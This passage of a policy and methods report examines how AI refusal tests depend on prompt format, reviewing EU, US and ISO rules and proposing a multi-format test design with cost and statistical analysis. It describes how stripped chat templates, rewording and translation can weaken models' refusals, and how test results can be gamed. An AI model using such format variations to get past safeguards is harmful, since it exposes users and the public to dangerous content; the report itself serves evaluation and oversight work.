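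The document treats refusals as a fault to look for during a capability test. A model that declines to answer a chemistry question gets no marks, even if it could have answered correctly, so the Network suggests searching the records for unintended refusals. A program can look for typical refusal phrases, but this method gave misleading results when Gu and colleagues removed a model's template. The Network also suggests using another model to read the replies, and says that evaluators should check its labels against human ones on a representative sample.

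## Laws, voluntary commitments and formal standards

The NIST draft and the Network's document are advice, so developers can ignore them without penalty. The EU's AI Act is binding and requires developers to evaluate the most capable models. Of the laws in Europe and the United States, it comes closest to requiring a test of format sensitivity, though it doesn't mention one.

### The EU's evaluation duty

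The AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) examined this duty and found no standards for the quality of such evaluations. They proposed four criteria: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability.

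According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Fines became possible a year later, and Enterprise DNA (2026) reported that the enforcement provisions took effect on 2 August 2026. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million.

The duty covers few companies. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A common rule of thumb for the amount is:

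operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The strongest evidence of template effects comes from the small models whose refusals weakened when Budathoki and colleagues altered their chat templates. These models fall well below the threshold, so the duty doesn't apply to them. A model with 3 billion parameters would need about 560 trillion tokens of training text to reach the threshold, many times more than developers normally use.

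### Would a single-format test comply?

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test advanced models. Appendix 3 requires signatories to ensure that their evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, three of the four criteria that Paskov and colleagues had proposed.

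A test in one format could meet two of these requirements. Reproducibility means that the same inputs and conditions give consistent results, and a fixed format makes that easier. Internal validity means that the results are accurate in the setting of the test. The glossary lists ways to show this, such as large samples, significance tests and rerunning the evaluation under different conditions. Reruns can vary "the strength of prompts", which is the nearest the Code comes to format variation. But the listed methods are examples joined by "and/or", so a developer could rely on a large sample and never change the prompt.

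External validity is harder to satisfy. The results must be good enough to serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". If a model's behaviour varies with format, a rate measured in one format is a poor proxy for its behaviour in others. Claude Fable 5.1's rates with and without the claude.ai system prompt, for example, could not stand in for each other. However, the glossary allows a developer to show external validity by documenting how the test differs from real use. A company might argue that it complied by reporting that it tested only one of the many formats its customers use. The EU's AI Office, which receives the companies' reports, could reasonably answer that disclosing the difference doesn't make the result a better proxy.

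Two further provisions strengthen the case for testing in several formats. Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to "match the expected use context" when they draw out a model's abilities and tendencies. The Code's examples are tools and scaffolding (the software around a model), but a deployer's system prompt is plausibly part of the use context too. Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to test their safeguards with a breadth and depth that depend on how much the release decision relies on them. If a developer concludes that a model with dangerous knowledge of biology is safe to release because it refuses to share that knowledge, the decision relies mostly on the refusals, and evidence from one wording would be thin. A developer that relied mainly on a separate classifier would have less need to vary the format when testing the model itself, but would need to test whether the classifier depends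 on wording.

Measure 7.2 of the chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also requires a signatory to report the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its justification for releasing the model would no longer hold. A host omitting an open-weight model's chat template is such a condition if the model then stops refusing requests about weapons. The developer can't report this without knowing about it, and the measure doesn't specify which conditions to test.

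On the most natural reading of the Code, a single-format test would not be enough for a developer that relies on refusals to justify a release, but it might be enough for other developers. The requirement could become stricter without any change to the text, because signatories must carry out evaluations that are at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, beyond what providers already accept as best practice. Zhou and colleagues published their experiment on wording more than a year after the Code. If similar studies accumulate, it will become harder to call a test that uses only one wording state of the art.

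Even a strict reading of the Code would not cover much of the problem. Signatories must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include risks from hateful or violent content. But a risk counts only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, and ordinary help with fraud or drugs would often not meet that condition.

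The list of risks doesn't include over-refusal either. One recital in the Code encourages methods that reduce biological risk "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", which gives developers a reason, but not a duty, to measure refusals of harmless requests. Elsewhere, much like the Network's document, the Code treats refusals as faults to find and fix in a capability test.

The public would not necessarily see the results either. Before release, signatories send the AI Office a detailed report, including the system prompt and the topics on which the model should refuse. They publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

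### US laws and the White House framework

Two US states require the largest developers to describe their tests. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. Both are transparency laws, so a company that tested refusals in only one format could comply by describing that test accurately. If the description was detailed enough, readers could still see which formats were missing.

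The federal government has a testing scheme, but it is voluntary and largely secret. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House had completed a framework ordered on 2 June. Its tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, not how consistently it refuses. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that only participating companies would know the details. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the tests vary the prompt. In September, the Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to release the framework.

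### The September pledges and the Paris Call

Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed voluntary pledges at a meeting with Trump. According to NPR, the companies promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions and values. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. NPR mentions no particular tests, and the evaluators it interviewed said that no standards govern how they work with the companies or what their reports must include.

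Without such standards, an outside evaluator may not have time for a thorough test. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before its release, but it received four and reduced the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, and the EU's Code gives the same figure as appropriate for most evaluations. An evaluator short of time would probably drop variations of a prompt before dropping whole subjects.

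The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. According to Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed it with ten companies and four civil-society groups. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, to hold everyone in the AI industry accountable, and to share information and early warnings.

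The Call lists subjects for evaluations but doesn't specify a test design. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and that non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. The French presidency announced no timetable or penalties. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards, but that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed.

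The directory could help even without a prescribed test. If it recorded the wording, language and system prompt used for each result, readers could at least avoid comparing one company's English result with another's average over seven languages.

### ISO and European standards

The "standardised protocols" in the AI Act could eventually come from formal standards. The Code recognises that signatories may be able to rely on international standards where these cover its requirements. The most relevant are from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its partner for electrical and electronic standards, the IEC:

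| Standard | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published in November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | Approved project, registered in April 2025 |
| ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8 | Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that use generative AI | Approved project with a working-group draft |
| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 | Robustness of neural networks: statistical methods | Draft for comment, February 2026 |

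"TS" stands for technical specification, "AWI" for approved work item and "DIS" for draft international standard. Companies can choose whether to follow these documents unless a law or contract requires them to.

Part 2 adapts existing software testing standards to AI and takes a risk-based approach (ISO, 2025). Testers identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and serious each problem is, and choose tests accordingly. Developers must decide how to deal with format sensitivity only if they have listed it as a risk, and even then they may accept the risk without testing.

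Equivalence partitioning, one of the techniques in Part 2, could even lead testers to overlook format. The tester divides possible inputs into groups that the software should treat alike, then tries examples from each group. This saves effort in ordinary software. If an online shop accepts an order for 20 items, it will probably accept one for 21. A tester might likewise group five wordings of one harmful request, because they all call for the same response, and try only one. But Zhou and colleagues found that models often refuse one wording and answer another. To catch this, the tester would have to put each wording or language in its own group.

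Part 7 is further from completion. ISO registered it as a new project on 15 April 2025, and *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, still listed it as an approved work item in August 2026. Its planned scope covers attack vectors, planning red-team exercises and reporting findings. Part 7 could include translation and rewording as methods of attack, but its scope doesn't include measuring how a model responds to people who simply write differently.

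Part 8 is the best candidate for a format test because it concerns text prompts and counts safety as part of quality. In June, ISO still listed Part 8 at stage 20.00, the registration of a new project, with a draft from the working group. InDiplomacy (2026) therefore overstated its progress in April when it reported that Singapore had "introduced a new international standard".

The proposal in *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence*, from the British standards body BSI, says that developers are asking for consistent methods that make results comparable. But the standard will be qualitative, setting out what testers should cover without specifying details such as a minimum number of prompts. If wording and language are among the things to cover, two companies could both comply, one with two paraphrases per request and the other with fifty, and their results would not be comparable.

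The fourth document, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3 Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), covers statistical methods for assessing neural networks in general. These methods could estimate how much a refusal rate varies between formats, but someone would still have to choose the formats and define an unsafe reply.

European standards bodies are also writing harmonised standards on accuracy and robustness to support the AI Act, mainly for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. The Act requires these systems to cope with errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people, and an applicant's unusual phrasing could count as one. But the requirement applies to a finished product in a listed use, so a developer that releases a general-purpose chatbot would not have to meet it.

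### Should the law specify a test?

Lawmakers could remove the ambiguity by naming the formats and the rates that every developer must report. Readers could then compare companies, and a company couldn't choose the wording that made its model look better. Outside evaluators would also be in a stronger position to negotiate with companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators, and argued that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

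Companies' record on earlier voluntary commitments supports some legal backing. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies on their 2023 commitments, based on what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and scores varied widely. A low score may partly reflect poor disclosure rather than a broken promise, but a duty to publish would also address poor disclosure.

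A public, fixed test has the weakness that developers can train for it. Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 5% of harmful requests in every format, and the law names five formats that account for 60% of real use. The developer trains on those five until the rate falls to 1%, while the rate elsewhere stays at 5%. The average in real use would be:

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6%

Training for the test has some value, since the test would have nearly halved the true rate. But the published figure of 1% would be less than half the true rate. The benefit depends on whether the named formats are common. Sadrieh and Štefánik's training experiments are a reason not to count on improvement in formats that aren't named.

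Hidden formats would make this kind of training harder, but they would also weaken accountability because the public couldn't judge whether the test was fair or relevant. Critics make much the same complaint about the White House framework. AILuminate's compromise is to publish some prompts and keep others hidden, and a legal test could do the same with formats.

A fixed test would also become outdated quickly. The AI Act's threshold shows the risk. According to the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter, it covered a handful of models when the Act passed, but estimates suggested it would cover hundreds within a few years. A list of wordings could become outdated even faster. Zhou and colleagues' rewordings exposed failures in all the older models they tested, but the newer GPT-5.4-mini's results hardly varied. If a law relied on such a list, every leading model might soon get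 a near-perfect score.

The law should probably require developers to measure and publish how format affects a model's responses to both harmful and harmless requests, and leave a technical body to choose and replace the formats. The EU already has part of this structure, with a broad duty in the Act and the details in a code. The drafting experts recommended reviewing the code regularly, for example every two years, which would be too slow for a list of test prompts. The technical body would need to update that list separately, perhaps with each generation of models.

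This arrangement is harder to enforce than a fixed test. A regulator can easily show that a company skipped a test named in law. But it would need expert evidence to show that a company's choice of formats fell short of the state of the art, and the company would usually know more about its model than the regulator.

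## How a pre-release format test could be built

A body that sets a format test has to decide which formats to include, how many are enough and what to report. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) offers a method that answers much of this for accuracy tests. The method would need several changes to work for refusals, but most of the missing parts already exist in other research.

### Sampling formats at random

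Lior and colleagues argue that a benchmark score should describe every version of a prompt with the same meaning, not just one arbitrary version. This set, which they call S, includes versions with different instruction phrasing, spacing and answer-option labels. They want to know the mean and variance of a model's score over S.

S is far too large to test in full, so the tester draws a random sample of n versions. The evaluation is reliable if this condition holds for both the mean and the variance:

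P(|value in the sample − value over S| > ε) < δ

Here ε is the largest error the tester will accept, and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Lior and colleagues suggest ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, so the estimated mean should be within one percentage point of the true one at least 90% of the time. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Choose ε and δ.
2. Decide which features of the prompt can vary without changing its meaning, and generate versions from them.
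3. Run a cheap reference model on many versions (they used 100) and treat the results as the truth. Then take smaller subsets of those versions and see how far their means and variances fall from the full set's. The required n is the smallest size at which 95% of subsets are within ε.
4. Draw n versions at random, run every model on all of them, and report the distribution of scores.

The third step can underestimate n when scores vary a lot, because the subsets are drawn from the same 100 versions that are treated as the full population. If scores had a standard deviation of 5 points across versions, the definition would require about 68 versions to estimate the mean, but the recipe would give about 50.

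Lior and colleagues tried the recipe on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok-3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, with three benchmarks of factual and scientific knowledge. Scores varied with the version on all three. The models' ranges often overlapped so much that there was no clear winner, and someone could have picked a version to support a particular ranking. The required n differed between models and between benchmarks, so no single number will suit every test. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B needed at least as many versions as Llama 3.3 70B, which suggests that testers can use a smaller model to set n for a larger one, though that comparison covers only two models from the same family.

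### What changes for refusals

A refusal rate can stay steady across formats even when different requests fail in each one. A safety test therefore also needs the union rate, which is the share of requests that get an unsafe reply in at least one format. Zhou and colleagues chose this measure partly because a safety test has no answer key, so the average has no correct score to approach.

The condition with ε and δ doesn't work well for a union rate, because each new format could raise the rate, whereas a sample's mean stabilises as the tester adds formats. A union rate is meaningful only together with the list of formats used to calculate it.

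A margin of one percentage point is also too wide for the best models. Claude Fable 5.1's rate of unsafe replies on claude.ai was 0.47%, so an error of one point would be more than twice that rate. A small reference model may predict refusals poorly, because Zhou and colleagues found that the most dangerous wording differed from model to model.

Checking that a new version keeps its meaning is harder too. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested accuracy on reworded exam questions, and accepted a change if the correct answer stayed the same and no necessary information was lost. Of the cases checked, 99.8% met that standard. A refusal test would need to check that the right response, to help or to refuse, stays the same. People can disagree about that, especially when a rewording makes a request vaguer.

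Finally, ReliableEval gives each version a single score, so it doesn't separate the effect of the version from chance. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own study. They attribute up to half of the variance in some models' results to the prompt, but treat their estimates as upper limits because they ran each prompt only once.

### Separating items, formats and chance

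A mixed model, a type of regression that divides variation among several sources, can make this separation. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), applied one to 22 language models on three benchmarks. They distinguish benchmark accuracy, measured on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy across all similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because the tester might have drawn harder or easier questions.

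Their method splits the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. In an example from NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables of data and the other about formal logic. They were more consistent on individual questions in the set about tables.

A format test would have to split the inconsistency further, into format and chance. This extends the NIST model. One way to write the extended version is:

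log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + aᵢ + b_f + c_if

Here p is the probability that the reply to request i in format f is unsafe, and μ sets the overall level. The term aᵢ is high for requests that tend to draw unsafe replies in any format, and b_f is high for formats that make unsafe replies more likely whatever the request. The last term, c_if, covers particular combinations, such as a request about fraud that draws an unsafe reply only in Chinese. Two runs with the same p can still differ by chance.

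In Zhou and colleagues' August results, the averages were steady but the results for individual requests were not, which suggests that b_f varies little and c_if varies a lot. A tester must run at least some prompts several times to separate c_if from chance.

Researchers have already used similar models. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) fitted them to results that included the safety benchmarks BBQ and SafetyBench, with a term for each prompt to account for repeated answers across settings and runs. Messing's model in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) includes terms for items, prompt versions, combinations of the two, and repeated runs. Messing recommends running a small pilot to estimate the size of each term, then calculating which additions would reduce the error most.

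Messing applied this to 141 replies to AILuminate prompts. Using three graders with three versions of the grading instructions cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one grader and one version. Using five versions and eight runs of each cost 120 times as much as that baseline and reduced the error by only another 5%. A tester should therefore run a pilot before paying for a full design, because the extra runs may add little precision. Messing varied the grader's instructions and not the users' requests, so these figures don't measure how much the wording of a request matters.

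A mixed model can't make up for a shortage of formats. Suppose a tester draws five formats at random and the unsafe rate has a standard deviation of 2 points between them. Under the usual assumption of a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 5.7 points. With 30 formats, the range would be about 1.6 to 2.7. Five formats are enough to show that wording matters for certain requests, but not to estimate precisely how much rates vary across all the ways people write.

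### A possible design

The proposed design below combines parts of published studies with some new choices. Nobody appears to have run it in full.

| Part | Proposal | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 370 harmful requests, each with a harmless partner on the same topic | Number from Zhou and colleagues; pairing adapted from Scale AI's Fortress |
| Chat template | The developer's own, the same template without role markers, and plain text | Adapted from Budathoki and colleagues |
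| System prompt | None, and one neutral sentence | Adapted from Anthropic's two settings |
| Wording and language | The original, a paraphrase, a hurried message with typing errors, a widely used language, and a language with little training data | Five forms as in Zhou and colleagues; new selection |
| Noise floor | Five runs of the unchanged prompt at the product's usual temperature | Five runs from Zhou and colleagues; temperature is new |
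| Grader | One model with fixed instructions, plus human checks in every format | Zhou and colleagues, with wider human checks |
| Results | Mean, spread and union rate, for harmful and harmless items separately | Union rate from Zhou and colleagues; combination is new |

The list of wordings includes typing errors because Romanou and colleagues found that changes to spelling or spacing can lower accuracy more than paraphrases do. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most damaging change to spelling or spacing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 6.5 points, compared with 0.4 for the most damaging paraphrase. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the drops were 9.3 and 5.7 points. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that a model may make questions easier by standardising the language. People should therefore write the paraphrases for a safety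 test, or at least some of them.

The list leaves out hypothetical questions, which Zhou and colleagues included, because too many of theirs lost the original intent.

Each harmless partner should share its harmful request's topic and some of its vocabulary, and go through the same rewordings. Matched pairs, which Zhou and colleagues lacked, would let a tester see whether a format makes a model more cautious or just less accurate. Suppose a translation raises refusals of harmful requests from 90% to 95% and refusals of their harmless partners from 2% to 12%. The model has become worse at telling the two kinds of request apart, although the first change looks like an improvement on its own.

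### Three numbers instead of one

Zhou and colleagues' published rates show why one number isn't enough. In the table below, the mean is the average rate of unsafe replies across their five forms, and the spread is the difference between the highest and lowest rates. Both are new calculations from the published rates.

| Model | Mean | Spread (points) | Union rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.8% | 2.7 | 12.4% |
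| GPT-4o-mini | 8.8% | 6.2 | 16.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.2% | 8.4 | 27.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.9% | 4.3 | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 13.2 | 25.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was safer than Gemini 2.5 Flash on average, but more of the requests had at least one form that Pro answered unsafely. A company worried about everyday misuse might therefore prefer Pro, while one worried about people who rephrase a question until it works might prefer Flash.

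The spread needs the most careful reading, because one poorly made format can make it large. DeepSeek-V3's spread is large mainly because only 6.8% of its replies to the indirect questions were unsafe, and some of those questions had lost their harmful intent. Testers should therefore publish the unsafe-reply rate for each format and the noise floor alongside the three summary numbers.

### What it would cost

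A test of 370 harmful requests in five wordings needs 1,850 responses. Three template conditions, two system prompts and five runs of everything multiply this by 30:

370 × 5 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 55,500 responses

The harmless partners double the total to 111,000 replies. If replies averaged 500 tokens and cost $25 per million tokens, the model's output would cost about $1,400, and grading would add to that. A leading developer could easily afford this. Human checking would be a bigger burden. Five wordings, three templates and two system prompts make 30 formats, and labelling 100 replies to harmful requests in each would take 100 hours at two minutes per reply.

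A fractional design, which runs only a chosen part of the full set of combinations, would need far fewer responses. It would treat the developer's template with the neutral system prompt as the default setting, leaving five other combinations of template and system prompt. For the harmful requests, it could have four parts:

| Part | Responses |
|---|---|
| All five wordings in the default setting | 1,850 |
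| The original wording in the other five settings | 1,850 |
| Four more runs of the original wording in the default setting | 1,480 |
| Each of the four rewordings once more, in one of the other five settings | 1,480 |
| Total | 6,660 |

This is 12% of the full design. It still allows the effect of wording to be compared with chance variation, because every request has five wordings run once and one wording run five times, all in the same setting.

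The saving comes mostly from testing fewer combinations of wording and setting. In the last part, the requests rotate through the settings so that each of the 20 remaining combinations gets 74 requests. A damaged template in Chinese would get 148, 74 with each system prompt. If it caused failures in 5% of them, the test would find about seven on average. The design also assumes that chance variation is similar across wordings, which a tester could check by repeating a few dozen of the translated prompts.

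Dropping some wordings would save more but miss more failures. In Zhou and colleagues' data, two of the five forms revealed 73% of the requests that failed in at least one, and four revealed 93%. A pilot would have to show whether those percentages hold for a different list of forms.

### What zero failures would prove

A leading model might pass all 370 harmful requests in some format. If its true rate of unsafe replies to similar requests is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁷⁰. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is the value of p that makes this chance 2.5%:

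p = 1 − 0.025^(1/370) ≈ 0.0099

A model with a true failure rate of nearly 1% could therefore still get a perfect result. Bounding the rate below 0.1%, the level AILuminate requires for its top grade, would take about 3,700 requests without a failure. Running the same 370 requests five times doesn't count as 1,850 requests, because a model that handles a request safely once will probably do so again.

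Small differences between formats are just as hard to detect. In the exact McNemar test, which both OpenAI and Zhou and colleagues use, at least six requests must change to reach the usual 5% level of significance, even if they all change in the same direction. With 370 requests, the test therefore can't confirm a change in the average smaller than 1.6%. With 2,000, the limit falls to 0.3%. A developer whose model has an unsafe rate below 1% would need 2,000 requests, or requests closer to the borderline.

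### Software that could run it

Testers wouldn't need to write much new software. They could use *Inspect*, an open-source framework that the UK AI Security Institute developed with Meridian Labs. Each Inspect evaluation has a dataset, a "solver" that obtains the model's answer and a "scorer" that grades it. Testers could put the five wordings in the dataset and add the system prompt through the solver. They could take some of the harmful and harmless items from Inspect's more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

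In Inspect's standard model-graded scoring, the tested model grades its own answers by default, so the tester must name a separate grader. Inspect's "prompt_template" function adds text around the user's message but doesn't change the chat template. To vary the chat template, the tester would run a downloaded model through software such as vLLM, which Inspect supports.

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation has a similar tool, *Moonshot*, for companies that build products on language models. Each test is a "recipe" with a dataset, a metric and, optionally, prompt templates and a grading scale. Users can write their own recipes, so they could add reworded items. The ready-made tests are less suitable. The foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* page lists AILuminate sets of 25 to 100 prompts for each hazard. Even a perfect score on 100 prompts leaves an upper bound of 3.6% on the failure rate. XSTest,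 which would measure over-refusal, is marked as coming soon.

### Stopping developers from choosing the formats

A developer that can choose its formats after seeing the results can make a model look much safer than it is. Messing gives a formula for the expected gain from trying K versions and reporting the best:

gain = (expected maximum of K standard normal draws) × (standard deviation between versions)

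Suppose a model's unsafe rate varies between formats, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the rates are normally distributed, the lowest of ten is on average about 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so a developer that tried ten formats and published only the lowest rate would be expected to report about 1.9%. Chatbot rankings provide a precedent. Messing cites an earlier study's finding that 27 private variants of Llama 4 were tested on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and that only the best result was published.

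Preregistration would make this harder. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, divides an evaluation into six phases. The evaluator sets goals, designs the test and writes a plan in the first three, then files the plan in a time-stamped repository before collecting data. At the end of the sixth phase, the evaluator files a report explaining every departure from the plan. For a format test, the plan would name the formats, the grader and how each rate is calculated. Ulurmak and Kurban give a useful list of the minimum details to publish: the exact template, the decoding settings, the order of items, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining results.

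The plan doesn't have to be public. Carro and colleagues would let evaluators share it with only a review board or a trusted third party, which would keep harmful prompts out of circulation. But a developer could still run the test in secret first, then choose which formats to register. Carro and colleagues think public registration discourages this, because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan. A stronger safeguard would be to let an outside evaluator draw some of the formats at random after the developer has registered the plan and stopped changing the model.

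Those formats should also stay hidden from the developer, who could otherwise train the model to handle them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a similar NIST programme, announced in July 2026, that tests models on datasets their developers can't see. For a format test, the testers could announce the types of variation, such as typing errors or translation into Swahili, but hide the prompts. They could also publish some prompts of each type for comparison. A model that did much better on the public prompts than on equally difficult hidden ones would probably have been trained on them.

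However, an evaluator who tests a hosted model has to send the hidden prompts to the developer's servers, where the developer might keep a copy, so the evaluator would need new versions of the prompts for each major release.

### Which formats count?

ReliableEval assumes that a tester can draw at random from all formats that preserve a prompt's meaning, but nobody has a list of them. Zhou and colleagues say their five forms are not a sample from a defined population, so their union rates apply only to those five.

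The choice of which prompt versions to include can greatly change the result. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Messing found that four versions of the prompt contributed only 2.7% of the uncertainty in the average score. A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the replies reached the length limit before giving an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share to 70%. Messing excluded that version because it changed the required form of the answer. That is reasonable, but a tester interested in how people write prompts could also justify keeping the version, since users often leave out instructions.

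Actual use is probably the best guide to the boundary for a safety test. Lior and colleagues treat all versions as equally likely, which is simple but unrealistic. A developer could instead weight each format by its share of real conversations. If 80% of users wrote in a language with a 3% unsafe rate and 20% in one with a 9% rate, the weighted average would be 4.2%, compared with 6% with equal weights. The weighted average better describes the typical user, but it would hide a serious failure in a language that few customers speak. This is another reason to publish the rate for each format.

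Outsiders don't have the developers' usage data, so a standards body would have to agree on a common list of formats to test. The list would be partly a convention, like the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. Comparisons between models would still be fair as long as everyone used the same list and revised it openly.

### Pass marks and hosted models

The statistics don't justify accepting a union rate of 5% and rejecting one of 6%. Existing grade boundaries can be just as arbitrary. A sample Moonshot recipe for toxic text gives an A for any score from 0 to 19, so a format that moved a model's score from 1 to 19 would leave its grade unchanged.

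A format test can be useful without a pass mark. A developer could compare a new model with its predecessor, or commit in the registered plan to examine every weapons request that the model answers safely in its original form but unsafely in another. A regulator that wanted a firm limit would have to base it on how much harm a failure could do.

The test would also have to differ between hosted and open-weight models. Customers of a hosted model normally can't change its chat template, so the three template conditions reduce to one and the full design falls from 55,500 responses to 18,500. For an open-weight model, the template conditions may be the most important part, and the developer could give hosts the same items to supplement its existing conformance checks. Because the two kinds of model would be tested on different lists of formats, the tester would have to recalculate their union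 rates using only the formats they share before comparing them.
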